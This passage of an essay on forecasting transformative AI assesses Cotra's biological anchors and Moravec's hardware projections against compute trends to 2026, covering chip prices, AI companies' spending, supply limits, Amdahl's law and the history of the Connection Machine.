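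Holden Karnofsky, who then helped to run Open Philanthropy, replied that Yudkowsky was attacking an assumption the report did not make. In *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, Karnofsky (2021) reads Cotra as estimating the cost of one brute-force route to transformative AI among many. By the time developers can afford that route, they will probably have taken it or found a cheaper one. The estimate therefore gives a soft upper limit on the date, and developers' use of a different method would not refute it. Karnofsky had already made this case in the essay *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*.

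This works well as a defence of the method, but it covers a more modest claim than the one that became famous. Cotra also recommends treating the probabilities in her report as a rough central estimate, because she thinks the reasons to expect later dates roughly balance the reasons to expect earlier ones. Most readers remembered the 2050s as a prediction, and Yudkowsky's argument about one-sided errors applies fully to a prediction.

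Yudkowsky also objected to the idea of a limit, arguing that a method can limit the date of human-level AI only if it can produce such AI. He suspected that scaling up the GPT design could not. He expected a GPT model the size of a brain to stop improving not very far beyond GPT-3, at about the level he imagined for GPT-4. This claim was the easiest in the exchange to test against later models.

### What the models of 2026 show

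Yudkowsky was wrong on that point. Alexander (2026), in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, finds that the scaling laws have mostly held and that nearly all the progress since 2020 can be measured in effective compute. No new method has made the old measurements meaningless.

Many leading models, though, now use a mixture-of-experts design, in which only some of the parameters are used for each token. Yudkowsky's dialogue mentions this design as an example of the kind of change that might upset the calculation, although he did not expect much of it. DeepSeek-V3, released in 2024, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token, so Cotra's fixed ratio of operations to parameters would make its running compute look about 18 times higher than it is. A forecaster can still express this saving as a factor and count it as algorithmic progress, whereas Yudkowsky had expected differences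 too deep to handle that way.

The lifetime anchor was the first to fail. GPT-4, released in 2023, did not transform the economy, even though Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train it. That is twenty times the anchor's requirement, before allowing for better algorithms.

The larger anchors assume the algorithms of 2020, so the fair comparison is with effective compute. Alexander reports a review by John Crox, based on Epoch AI's data, that puts its growth at 10.7-fold a year, well above what Cotra expected, mainly because she underestimated algorithmic progress. Six years at that rate multiply GPT-3's training compute by about 1.5 million:

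3 × 10²³ × 1.5 million ≈ 5 × 10²⁹

This puts the 2026 frontier just below the short-horizon anchor. At the same pace, the frontier would reach the medium-horizon anchor a little over three years later.

Alexander thinks the medium horizon is the most plausible of the three, and cites METR's time horizons as support. In March 2026, models could already do most tasks that take people seconds, and were progressing through tasks that take hours towards those that take a full day. Since AI had not yet transformed the world, a horizon of seconds was evidently too short. A horizon of years seemed too long, because people can split most projects into pieces that take less than a year. He also found that dropping all the other anchors barely changes the model's estimate, because the high and low ones cancel out.

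However, the two horizons measure different things. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR's original paper on its measurement, lists Cotra's effective horizon length among its forerunners, but METR measures the length of tasks that finished models can complete, while Cotra's horizon is the wait for feedback during training. A language model in pretraining gets feedback on every token. Models that learned most of what they know this way, with reinforcement learning added later, now complete tasks that take a person many hours. Evidently, learning to do long tasks has not required equally long waits for feedback throughout training. This counts in favour of the short-horizon anchor, which Alexander is too quick to rule out, and models trained over the next year or so should provide a direct test of it.

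The genome anchor and the medium-horizon network both need 10³³ FLOP, so progress in AI cannot show which is more accurate. The long-horizon and evolution anchors would look wrong only if transformative AI arrived with much less compute than they require. Nothing seen so far suggests that developers will need as much compute as those two anchors require, but Yudkowsky's argument against the evolution anchor never depended on evidence from AI models.

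Epoch AI's Direct Approach uses scaling laws instead of biology. It estimates how much training a model would need before a judge could no longer tell its writing from a person's, even in a text as long as a scientific paper. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) gives the approach's median date as around 2033, as of March 2026. Forecasters who use this approach don't have to guess how fast a neuron computes, but they must decide how long a convincing text has to be before they count the model as intelligent.

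## Projecting the price of computing and who will pay for it

A requirement of 100 million MIPS, or of 10³³ FLOP, gives a date only once the forecaster knows how much computing people will be able to buy. That supply is a product:

supply = price-performance × spending

The supply of computing is price-performance, or computing per dollar, multiplied by spending. For training compute, the forecaster also multiplies by the time the machines run. If a dollar buys 1.3 times as much computing each year and buyers spend three times as much, supply grows 3.9-fold a year. Moravec projected price-performance from a century of data and dealt with spending in a few sentences. His price forecast has held up well, but his spending assumption was wrong by several orders of magnitude.

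### A century of computing per $1,000

The chart in Moravec's 1998 article plots how many MIPS $1,000 bought, using 150 machines built between 1900 and 1997. The points curve upwards on a logarithmic scale, which means the growth rate itself rose. Between 1900 and 1940, calculating machines became about a thousand times faster than calculation by hand, which is ten doublings, or one every four years. From 1940 to 1980, the computing that a fixed sum bought grew a millionfold, which is 20 doublings, or one every two years. His 18-month and 12-month doubling times cover the years after 1980.

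Moravec credited the acceleration to competition and to engineers' use of computers to design new ones. The time needed to bring out a new generation had shrunk from two years to less than nine months. But the 12-month doubling time was based on only a few years of data, and it seems slightly too short given Moravec's own numbers. *Power and Presence* (Moravec 1998), a web page drawn from a chapter of his next book, lists personal computers at 10 MIPS in 1993, 30 in 1995 and over 100 in 1997. A tenfold gain in four years is a doubling every 14 or 15 months.

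The table shows how much the assumed doubling time changes the date when a cheap computer reaches 100 million MIPS. It uses two starting points from Moravec's texts, the personal computer of 1997 and the typical AI researcher's machine of 1998.

| Doubling time | From 100 MIPS in 1997 | From 500 MIPS in 1998 |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 2017 | 2016 |
| 18 months | 2027 | 2024 |
| 24 months | 2037 | 2033 |

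Lengthening the doubling time from 12 months to 24 delays the projected date by 18 to 20 years. Moravec wrote that suitable machines would appear in the 2020s "at the present rate" and in homes before 2030, which could be a decade or more later than a 12-month doubling implies. He seems to have allowed for slower progress, and that allowance proved necessary.

Others expected the growth to stop. In the mid-1970s, when the finest details on a chip were approaching 3 micrometres, experienced engineers published many warnings that progress would soon end, but it then sped up. In 1996, new articles predicted that progress in electronics would last perhaps another decade, citing excess heat, leaking transistors and factories that cost nearly a billion dollars. Moravec replied that laboratories already had solutions and that companies would pay to develop them. He expected components based on quantum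 interference to begin replacing ordinary transistors.

### Why single processors stopped getting much faster

Until the early 2000s, a smaller transistor was also a faster one that used less power. The power a circuit consumes is roughly

power = C × V² × f

where C is its capacitance (how much charge it takes to switch it), V is the voltage and f is the clock rate, the number of steps per second. If engineers shrank every dimension by 30%, they could lower C and V by 30% and raise f by about 40%. Each transistor then used half the power and took up half the area, so the chip ran faster without getting hotter.

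By about 2005 engineers could hardly lower the voltage further, because transistors at very low voltages leak current even when they are switched off. After that, raising the clock speed made chips hotter. Intel sold a 33-megahertz processor in 1990 and a 3,800-megahertz one in 2004, but twenty years later the fastest desktop processors ran at only about 6,000 megahertz. Single-processor performance grew 52% a year from 1986 to 2003, 23% a year from then until 2011, and 12% a year for several years afterwards, according to John Hennessy and David Patterson's standard textbook on computer architecture. The doubling time rose from 20 months to more than three years, and then to about six years.

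Heat became a serious problem roughly when the 1996 articles predicted. Manufacturers could still fit more transistors on a chip, though, and used them to put several processors on each one. Moravec had expected multiprocessor chips with over 100,000 MIPS within about a decade, and desktop chips passed that speed around 2010.

Graphics chips went much further in the same direction. To draw a picture for a game, a computer repeats the same short calculation for millions of points, and most of these calculations don't depend on one another. Designers could therefore fill a chip with hundreds of simple arithmetic units instead of a few complicated processors. Multiplying tables of numbers, which is most of the computation in a neural network, can be divided up in the same way. In 2007, Nvidia made its graphics chips much easier to program for other purposes. Five years later, researchers at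 the University of Toronto used two of Nvidia's GTX 580 gaming cards to train AlexNet, the image-recognition network that started the boom in deep learning.

The table gives Nvidia's launch prices and peak speeds for 32-bit numbers.

| Graphics card | Launch | Price | Trillion operations per second | Price of 10¹⁴ operations per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8800 GTX | 2006 | $599 | 0.35 | $173,000 |
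| GTX 580 | 2010 | $499 | 1.6 | $32,000 |
| GTX 1080 Ti | 2017 | $699 | 11.3 | $6,200 |
| RTX 3080 | 2020 | $699 | 29.8 | $2,300 |
| RTX 5080 | 2025 | $999 | 56.3 | $1,800 |

Over these 18 years the price-performance of the cards doubled about every 33 months, more slowly than in any postwar period on Moravec's chart. Much of the growth that kept his forecast on course came before 2006, when a buyer could switch from an ordinary processor to a graphics chip. In 1998 a cheap computer did a few hundred million instructions per second, and eight years later $599 bought 350 billion arithmetic operations per second. Part of that thousandfold gain comes from the change of unit from instructions to arithmetic operations.

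### What 10¹⁴ operations a second costs

The RTX 5080 does about 113 trillion operations per second with 16-bit numbers. At its launch price, the 10¹⁴ operations per second that Moravec estimated for the brain therefore cost about $890, or about $1,800 with 32-bit numbers. Shops have often charged more than the launch price, and the buyer also needs the rest of a computer. But $1,000 in 1998 bought about as much as $2,000 did in 2025.

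If 16-bit operations count, the machine Moravec described arrived around 2025, within his deadline. In that case, the average doubling time since 1998 was about 18 months, the same pace he had found for the 1980s.

If only ordinary instructions count, the forecast is on track to fail. A 16-core desktop processor that runs at 5 billion cycles per second and completes four instructions per cycle in each core reaches 320,000 MIPS, about 1/300 of what the forecast requires. Recent growth in processor speed does not suggest that home computers will close that gap by 2030. The more generous count, which includes the arithmetic done by graphics chips, seems fairer because today's AI runs on that arithmetic. But Moravec expected a general-purpose machine, and he got the date right because of a kind of chip that his article does not mention.

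AI companies pay more than gamers do. Two Epoch AI reports give a sense of the price. *The finances of AI* puts the up-front cost of a one-gigawatt data centre at $38 billion, and *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI's 1.9 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2025 held the equivalent of 1.7 million H100 chips. Together these figures imply a cost of roughly $42,000 for each H100's worth of computing, including its share of the building, cooling and network. At that price, 10¹⁴ 16-bit operations per second cost about $4,300, though they would cost less in a data centre full of the newest chips.

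### Who would buy a $20 million brain?

Supercomputers reached the estimated computing power of the brain long before home computers did. IBM's BlueGene/L passed 10¹⁴ operations per second in 2005, using 64-bit numbers. Its owners ran physics simulations on it, much as Moravec had predicted. He had asked why anyone would tie up a $20 million machine to develop "one ersatz-human" when millions of real people were available for less, so he based his forecast on when $1,000 machines would be powerful enough.

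This reasoning compares the price of a machine with the cost of the one person it replaces. It would be correct if each artificial mind had to be developed separately on its own computer. But once developers have paid to train a model they can copy it almost for free, and each chip that runs it can answer many people at once. So

cost per user = training cost ÷ number of users + running cost for one user

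If training a model costs $200 million and 100 million people use it, training costs $2 per user. The developer can then afford a computer that no employer would buy to replace one worker. Moravec's comparison with human wages still applies to the cost of running the model, which has to compete with the price of a person's time.

Moravec's article points out that animals learn individually, whereas robots can copy what another robot has learned, and that every customer's copy of a speech-recognition program is "born" fully educated. It therefore proposes factory supercomputers to train robots. But Moravec didn't apply this idea to the budget. If a robot's brain costs $1,000, a factory computer 1,000 times as powerful costs about $1 million at the same price per operation. According to Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Anthropic paid almost $10 billion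 for computing and related infrastructure between July and September 2026. At that rate, it spends $1 million every 13 minutes and $20 million in less than five hours.

Earlier in his career, Moravec had imagined budgets on this scale. In his first write-up in 1974, he recalled thirty years later, he thought an effort like the Apollo programme could connect a million microprocessors in about ten years for a few billion dollars. By the end of the 1970s he was hoping for the kind of effort that went into weapons laboratories. In the mid-1980s he gave up on a supercomputer for AI and based his forecast on a $10,000 machine, then on a $1,000 one.

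Going from $3 billion to $1,000 lowers the budget by a factor of three million. With an 18-month doubling time, that delays the forecast date by about 32 years, three times the delay from the hundredfold rise in his brain estimate over the same period. Moravec had watched AI laboratories make do with 1-MIPS machines for decades, so he had good reason to expect small budgets. He assumed that recent scarcity would continue, just as other forecasters assume that a recent boom will.

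### What companies spend now

By Epoch AI's estimates, the compute used in the largest training runs has grown four- to fivefold a year, although there is little data on closed models after early 2025. AI chips have become only about 30% more cost-effective each year. If one takes 4.5-fold as the growth in compute, better price-performance accounts for about a sixth of it on a logarithmic scale. More chips and longer runs, both of which cost money, account for most of the rest. (Switching to shorter numbers has also helped, so the hardware's true share may be somewhat larger.)

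A forecaster who held spending constant would have greatly underestimated the supply of computing. Growing from the 3 × 10²³ FLOP used to train GPT-3 to 10²⁶ FLOP takes 22 years at 30% a year, but less than four years at 4.5-fold a year.

The industry's supply of chips has grown more slowly than the largest training runs. Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* gives the growth of the total stock, and Josh You's *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* gives the growth of chipmakers' quarterly sales. The other figures below come from Epoch AI's estimates and You's work on Anthropic.

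| Quantity | Growth per year |
|---|---|
| Compute in the largest training runs | 4–5× |
| OpenAI's total computing power, 2023–25 | About 4× |
| Anthropic's spending on compute | 4× |
| World stock of AI computing power, since 2022 | 3.3× |
| Computing power of AI chips sold per quarter, since 2024 | 2.5× |
| Large cloud companies' capital spending | 1.7× |
| Computing per dollar of AI chip | 1.3× |

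The stock cannot keep growing faster than sales. If sales continue to rise 2.5-fold a year, growth in the stock will slow towards that rate, even if nothing goes wrong with the build-out. Growth rates also depend on the unit of measurement. Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* finds that the capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year in which 8-bit computing power grew 2.6-fold. The first figure is the better one for forecasting the capacity to run AI.

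Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported in April that the large cloud companies would invest nearly $700 billion over the year, though some of that pays for leases, power contracts and upkeep. Epoch AI expected worldwide investment in AI chips and data centres to approach an annual rate of $1 trillion in 2026, almost 1% of world output. Forecasts one quarter ahead have been very accurate. Epoch AI's newsletter, *The Epoch Brief* (2026), compares a February projection of $155.1 billion for the first quarter with an actual figure of $156.1 billion.

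Revenue is much smaller than investment but is growing faster. In *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026), Epoch AI puts Anthropic's annualised revenue at about $9 billion at the end of 2025 and more than $47 billion by May 2026, and OpenAI's at more than $25 billion by February 2026. Together that is less than a tenth of the investment, but the two companies used only 15 to 20% of the world's working AI chips at the end of 2025. Much of the remaining capacity is used to run other companies' models or to select what people see on social media.

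A company's spending is a poor guide to the size of any one model. Ben Cottier and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the cost of the largest training runs had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016, a rate that would bring the first billion-dollar run by 2027. But according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said in December 2026 that most of the Claude models released that year were trained with less than 10²⁶ FLOP, some with much less.

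Suppose developers rent H100 chips at $3 an hour and get 40% of their peak 16-bit speed. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP then takes about 70 million chip-hours and costs about $210 million. Anthropic is spending close to $40 billion a year on compute, so one such run would use about 0.5% of a year's spending. The rest pays for experiments, other models and serving customers.

Extending the trend in training compute from GPT-4 at 4.5-fold a year gives about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP by late 2026, more than 50 times the level that most Claude models stayed below. The comparison isn't quite fair, because some Claude models may have exceeded that level. Vladimir Nesov, commenting under *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), thinks the strongest ones, Mythos and Fable, may well have done so. Even so, forecasters can no longer rely on the trend line to tell them how much compute a leading model received. McCandlish similarly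 concluded that training compute tracks progress at the frontier less closely than outsiders assume.

### What could bend the supply curve

The leading companies have kept quadrupling their computing each year partly by taking a larger share of the world's chips, and that share cannot exceed 100%. In Epoch AI's illustration, OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20% and quadruple their computing each year while the world's stock triples. They would have about 40% after two and a half years and 80% after five. To continue at that pace, they would then need total investment to more than double every year. If investment started at $1 trillion in 2027 and only doubled each year, it would reach $16 trillion in 2031, about half of what the US economy now produces in a year. Epoch AI concludes that the growth can't last unless AI transforms the economy first.

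If spending on chips stopped rising, the stock of computing power would keep growing, but at a slowing rate. Suppose the stock triples in one year and spending then stays flat, while chips provide 30% more computing per dollar each year and none wear out. The stock would still grow by 87% in the next year, 60% in the year after and 49% in the third.

Electricity sets a similar limit. OpenAI's data centres grew from 0.2 gigawatts in 2023 to 0.6 in 2024 and 1.9 in 2025. If their power use kept tripling every year, it would reach about 460 gigawatts at the end of 2030, nearly as much as the whole United States uses on average today. OpenAI expects slower growth, to more than ten gigawatts in 2027. A 2024 US Energy Department report, cited in AIAIAI.FYI's *AI data center map*, projected that data centres of all kinds would use 6.7 to 12% of the country's electricity by 2028, up from 4.4% in 2023.

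The near future looks less constrained. Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Patel (2026), in *Datacenters 2027*, count 60 gigawatts of data centres under construction. More than 24 of those gigawatts, at 40 sites, are due in 2027 and well advanced, most with cooling and electrical equipment already in place outside. The investor Brad Gerstner had guessed that only about 25 gigawatts would be built that year, a figure these 40 sites alone nearly reach. The three analysts work for SemiAnalysis, which sells data on this construction and benefits from attention to it. Still, half-finished buildings are good evidence about 2027, though they are no evidence about 2030.

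The same analysts suggest that the shortage could move from buildings to chips, and there are already signs of this. Memory made up 63% of the component cost of AI chips in early 2026, up from 52% two years before, and the hourly price of renting a chip rose by about 30% in the first months of the year. Moravec's chart doesn't allow for a rise in the price of computing, because he treated price-performance as determined by technology alone. But when demand for AI output grows about tenfold a year and supply only three- to fourfold, as *The Epoch Brief* reports, buyers bid up the price of the same chip. Suppliers do respond, though. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, the computing power of Google's AI chips shipped by the chipmaker Broadcom doubled in a single quarter of 2026.

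Capital spending by five large cloud and internet companies was on course to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026, so further growth depends more on borrowing. Epoch AI examined nearly $50 billion of debt behind Anthropic's build-out to see whether lenders would finance this kind of expansion. In the largest deal, investors committed $34.5 billion to a separate company that buys the chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Broadcom, which profits from the chips, promised to cover most losses on $30 billion of that sum if Anthropic stops paying. Lenders accepted 5.75% interest on the main part of the protected debt but demanded 8.5% on the unprotected $4.5 billion.

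Epoch AI takes this as a sign that finance is unlikely to be the immediate limit, which seems right for the next year or two. But the arrangement would weaken if demand for AI fell, because Anthropic would find it harder to pay at the same time as the chips that serve as security lost value and Broadcom sold fewer of them. A maker of AI computers can lose its customers suddenly, as Thinking Machines did before its bankruptcy in 1994.

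In a Gallup poll from March 2026, quoted on the AIAIAI.FYI map, 71% of US adults opposed AI data centres in their area. New York's governor issued an executive order on very large data centres in July, and AIAIAI.FYI's *Energy & data centers* describes a lawsuit by the Tonawanda Seneca and the Sierra Club against a 500-megawatt project in the state. So far, opposition seems to have had little effect on total supply. The map shows eight contested, blocked or cancelled projects and 96 large sites in operation or under construction, and the 500-megawatt project is less than 1% of the capacity SemiAnalysis counts as under construction. Opposition may matter more for sites that companies have not yet chosen, but that would affect supply only around the end of the decade.

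Companies can also decide to wait. Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January, according to an essay by its chief executive, Dario Amodei, quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). The aim was to protect the model's weights better and improve its alignment. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that no security incident prompted the delay and that Amodei said Anthropic would extend it if necessary.

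If training compute grows 4.5-fold a year, it grows by a factor of about 1.2 in six weeks. If all developers waited six weeks once, a forecast date would move back by six weeks. A delay by Anthropic alone would move it less, because its American rivals are rarely more than a few months behind. Amodei also proposed legal speed limits on AI systems that improve AI. Such a limit could lower the growth rate, which would delay distant targets more than near ones.

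### How forecasting models treat the limits

Cotra's 2020 model makes spending an explicit variable. It assumes a $1 billion training run by 2025, with spending doubling every two years until it reaches 1% of the largest economy's output. It projects price-performance separately, on a curve that also levels off. The model includes the financial ceiling that Epoch AI describes, but it doesn't represent electricity, factories or local politics separately, so a user has to allow for them by choosing slower growth.

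In Davidson's model, companies invest faster once AI proves valuable, which fits the way Anthropic's revenue attracted lenders. Part of the money pays for research into better chips, although each improvement is harder to find than the last. The model lets supply accelerate more than Cotra's fixed schedule does, so its results depend heavily on how quickly companies can build factories and power stations as spending grows.

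Forecasters who extend the trend in time horizons usually don't model the supply of computing. They assume, often without saying so, that it will keep growing as it did while the trend formed. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) makes this assumption explicit with a model in which investment in compute also drives algorithmic progress, and the growth rate of time horizons is proportional to the growth rate of compute.

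Suppose horizons double every six and a half months while compute grows 4.5-fold a year. If compute growth slows to 2.1-fold a year, half the rate on a logarithmic scale, the doubling time increases to 13 months. A target ten doublings away then takes almost eleven years to reach instead of five and a half.

The proportionality depends on ruling out a "software-only singularity", in which AI systems improve their own methods so fast that progress keeps accelerating without more chips. McCandlish, by contrast, thinks that compute will remain an important foundation for research, but that as AI takes over more of the work on algorithms, abilities could improve faster even if training runs hardly grow.

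## Turning peak speed into useful work: the Connection Machine and Strategic Computing

A price such as $890 for 10¹⁴ operations per second is based on a chip's peak speed, which real programs almost never reach. In *Ultracomputers*, Bell (1992) defined the peak as the performance that a manufacturer guarantees no program will exceed. Gordon Bell, who had designed the VAX, a standard machine in AI laboratories, also passed on a list of twelve ways to make a parallel computer look faster than it is. One is to time a single processor and multiply by the number of processors, which is how ICOT arrived at its figure for PIM/p.

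The usual test of a supercomputer was Linpack, a program that solves a large set of linear equations. In 1992 NEC's SX-3, with only four processors, reached 90% of its peak speed on Linpack. Bell estimated that large, well-written applications ran at a quarter to a half of the Linpack rate, so they would have reached about 22 to 45% of that machine's peak. Computers with many more processors were harder to keep busy. One such computer could do 14 billion operations per second out of a possible 20 billion, but only when solving about 25,000 equations. On the 1,000 equations more typical of customers' problems, several thousand processors delivered almost nothing.

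For a compute forecast, the useful supply of computing power is the peak speed multiplied by the share of it that the program gets. A share of one half delays the forecast date by one doubling, or 18 months at the usual pace, and a share of 1% delays it by almost seven doublings, or ten years.

### Amdahl's law

Extra processors speed up only the part of a program that they can share. Gene Amdahl, a computer designer at IBM, made this argument in 1967. If F is the fraction of the work that divides perfectly and N is the number of processors, then

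speedup = 1 ÷ ((1 − F) + F ÷ N)

Suppose a job takes 100 hours on one processor, and 5 of those hours go to steps that must run one after another. With 65,536 processors, the other 95 hours shrink to about five seconds. The 5 hours remain, so the job runs just under 20 times as fast, and nearly all the processors are idle for nearly all of the run.

| Processors | Speedup if 5% of the work is indivisible | Speedup if 0.1% is indivisible |
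|---|---|---|
| 16 | 9 | 16 |
| 256 | 19 | 204 |
| 65,536 | 20 | 985 |

A program has to divide 99.9% of its work among 1,000 processors to reach even half their possible speed, and about 99.998% among 65,536 processors.

The law's limit applies only if the problem stays the same size. In 1987 a team at Sandia National Laboratory ran three problems on a computer with about 1,000 processors and got a speedup of about 600. The formula implies that roughly 0.07% of the work could not be divided among the processors. The team calculated that with more memory it could run larger versions of the problems and reach a speedup of 1,000, since the overhead would then be a smaller share of the total. AI developers also enlarge the problem when they buy more chips to train a larger model instead of training the old one faster.

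### A processor for every fact

As a student at MIT's Artificial Intelligence Laboratory in the late 1970s, Danny Hillis was struck that the fastest computers could not recognise a face, while brains did it easily with much slower components (Thelen, *Connection Machine*). Fahlman, Hinton and Sejnowski (1983) drew the same conclusion, arguing in *Massively Parallel Architectures for AI* that some intelligent behaviour needs enormous computing power and that massive parallelism was the most plausible way to supply it.

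Hillis's answer was the Connection Machine. The full version of the first model, the CM-1, had 65,536 processors, each of which handled one bit at a time and had only 4,096 bits of memory, for a total of 32 megabytes. All the processors executed the same instruction at the same time, each on its own data, an arrangement called SIMD (single instruction, multiple data).

The Connection Machine's name refers to the network that joined its processors. Sixteen processors shared each chip, and Hillis connected the 4,096 chips in a 12-dimensional hypercube. Each chip had a 12-digit binary number and was wired to the 12 chips whose numbers differed from its own in exactly one digit. Each hop could change one digit to match the destination's number, so a message needed at most 12 hops to reach any other chip. Hillis wanted this network for semantic networks, which store knowledge as links between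 concepts. Each concept could have its own processor, and messages could follow the links.

Thinking Machines, Hillis's company, also developed a different kind of AI program for the computer. Craig Stanfill and David Waltz, who both worked there, called it memory-based reasoning. It had no rules and relied on stored examples. Waltz, in *The Prospects for Building Truly Intelligent Machines*, an essay published in the journal Daedalus in 1988, explained how it could diagnose a patient:

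1. Each processor holds the record of one earlier patient, with the symptoms and the diagnosis.
2. The computer sends the new patient's symptoms to all the processors at once.
3. Each processor calculates how close its own record is to the new case.
4. The computer finds the closest records and, if they are close enough, proposes their diagnosis.

Most of the work is in the third step. A symptom that nearly always goes with one diagnosis should count for more than a common one, so the program has to gather statistics from all the records before it can measure closeness. But the comparisons are independent, so 65,536 processors can make 65,536 of them in the time of one. Amdahl's law therefore limits this method about as little as it limits any in AI.

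The method also worked. *Massively Parallel Artificial Intelligence and Grand Challenge AI Applications* (Kitano, 1993) compared two programs that classified American census returns by occupation and industry. A memory-based program got 57% of occupations and 83% of industries right, while an expert system got 37% and 57%. No one had to write classification rules for the memory-based program. But Waltz acknowledged that the medical program made no use of patients' histories and could not work out that a dose should depend on the patient's weight.

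### From artificial intelligence to airflow

Few AI laboratories could afford the CM-1, which cost $5 million. *The Rise and Fall of Thinking Machines* (Taubes, 1995) describes an early argument at the company over whether to build for that market. Howard Resnikov, a research director, wanted a flexible computer that could run whatever customers needed. Hillis and Sheryl Handler, the chief executive, wanted a machine for AI, and after a year they got their way.

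Scientists and engineers were the main buyers of supercomputers, and the CM-1 suited them badly. It could not run Fortran, the language they had written their programs in, and it had no circuits for floating-point arithmetic. Its one-bit processors needed at least 32 steps to add two 32-bit numbers and about a thousand to multiply them. Thinking Machines sold seven CM-1s, most of them with a subsidy from DARPA.

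The company fixed both faults with the CM-2, which had a version of Fortran and up to 2,048 floating-point chips, one for every 32 small processors. Many of the first customers then did most of their computing on those chips and ignored the 65,536 processors that made the machine special. At NASA's Ames Research Center, for example, scientists used the CM-2 to simulate airflow and particle motion at hypersonic speed.

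Schreiber (1990), in *An Assessment of the Connection Machine*, gives an unusually specific account of where the speed went. Robert Schreiber worked at Ames and admired the machine, which he called a breakthrough, largely because programmers found a single stream of instructions much easier to handle than thousands of separate ones. But he found waste at several levels:

- The memory attached to 32 small processors could not deliver numbers fast enough to keep their floating-point chip busy.
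- The network carried messages at about 1% of the speed of the arithmetic, so any program that communicated often was slow.
- The machine's built-in instructions moved data needlessly. Suppose each processor handles 64 neighbouring points on a line, and the program replaces every value with the sum of the two beside it. Only two numbers have to arrive from other processors, but the CM-2 moved 128.

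The slow network slowed AI programs most. Schreiber listed AI, along with geometry and the study of graphs, among the fields whose programs depend on irregular communication. A semantic network is a graph, so the computer was least efficient at the work Hillis had invented it for. Physical simulations ran more efficiently because they mostly exchange data between neighbouring points. In 1989 a team from Mobil and Thinking Machines won a prize for a calculation that ran at 6 billion operations per second on a CM-2, about 30% of the 20 billion peak that Bell gives for the machine.

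Ordinary processors were meanwhile catching up. Schreiber pointed out that chips with two to three times the CM-2's clock rate were already easy and low-risk to design. If mass-produced processors double in speed every 18 months, a special design that starts with a fourfold advantage loses it in three years, which is about how long it takes to bring out a new generation of computers. Thinking Machines switched to ordinary processors with the CM-5, announced in October 1991. It used the same kind of processor as Sun's workstations, with added arithmetic units, and the processors no longer all had to execute the same instruction at the same time. In Japan, ordinary processors also caught up with ICOT's special ones.

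The company argued for 18 months before making the decision, and by then it was behind schedule. The standard chips it had picked weren't ready, so some customers got older, slower ones, and the first CM-5s ran more slowly than the CM-2. In August 1991 the Wall Street Journal had revealed that DARPA had subsidised the sale of about 24 Connection Machines, for a total of $55 million, a fifth of the company's revenue to date. The government stopped the subsidies. Thinking Machines lost $17 million in 1992 and filed for bankruptcy in August 1994.

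Many people blamed the company's failure on the end of the Cold War and the resulting cuts in science funding. Taubes blames the management, which signed a ten-year lease at $6 million a year and scorned the growing market for searching business records. Hillis later complained that "the real money is in handling Wal-Mart's inventory". Both accounts are plausible, but the subsidies matter most for a forecaster. A few sales arranged by one government agency had looked like the start of a market, and Bell thought the company had extrapolated from them. Yet the four fastest computers in the world in 1993 were all Connection Machines, according to Wikipedia's *Thinking Machines Corporation*.

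Bell and Hillis had bet on the outcome in 1990. According to a 1996 article in *Upside* magazine, Bell would win if the fastest sustained calculation in the last quarter of 1995 ran on a machine with fewer than 100 processors, and Hillis would win if it ran on one with more than 1,000. Bell was confident, and his 1992 article *Massively Parallel Computers* described the funding for massive parallelism as bright and its applications as "microscopic". When the bet came due, he claimed victory, while Hillis suggested that the result might fall between the two numbers. The fastest computer on the November 1995 Linpack ranking had 140 processors.

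By the middle of 1996 the fastest computer had 1,024 processors. In December of that year Intel's ASCI Red, which used more than 7,000 ordinary microprocessors, became the first computer to run Linpack at a trillion operations per second. Every leader since has had more than a thousand processors. Hillis was right about the number of processors, though his deadline was about six months too early. He was wrong about what kind they would be.

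### What the parallel machines led people to forecast

Waltz's essay in Daedalus includes a full compute forecast with a budget of $20 million, the price of the most expensive supercomputers of 1988. Its estimates of the brain came from the mathematician Jack Schwartz, who had just taken over DARPA's computing office.

| | The brain | What $20 million bought in 1988 | Assumed growth | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
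| Processing | 7 × 10¹⁹ bits per second | 1.8 × 10¹³ bits per second | 1,000-fold in ten years | 2012 |
| Memory | 4 × 10¹⁶ bytes | 4 × 10¹⁰ bytes | Tenfold in five years | 2017 |

The two rows assume very different rates of growth. The price of memory had fallen tenfold every five years for 35 years, and Waltz continued the trend. For processing, he adopted the goal of DARPA's Strategic Computing programme, which amounts to a doubling every 12 months. He argued that this was realistic because the Connection Machine had reached its speed without exotic materials or extreme miniaturisation, so those improvements were still to come. But designers can gain speed by switching to parallel processing only once. After that, a machine with a fixed price speeds up only as fast as its chips get cheaper.

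In 2012 the world's fastest computer was Titan, at Oak Ridge in Tennessee. It cost about $97 million and had a peak speed of 27 quadrillion operations per second on 64-bit numbers. Counting each operation as 64 bits gives 1.7 × 10¹⁸ bits per second, so $20 million would have bought about 1/200 of the speed Waltz expected. The conversion is rough, but it implies that speed for a fixed price had doubled every 20 months since 1988, close to the long-run trend. Using DARPA's goal instead of that trend put the date more than ten years too early.

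The memory forecast was more accurate. By 2017, 4 × 10¹⁶ bytes of working memory cost a few hundred million dollars, at least ten times the budget, but the same amount of disk storage cost about a million dollars. Waltz had predicted in a footnote that disks would be cheap enough well before 2017.

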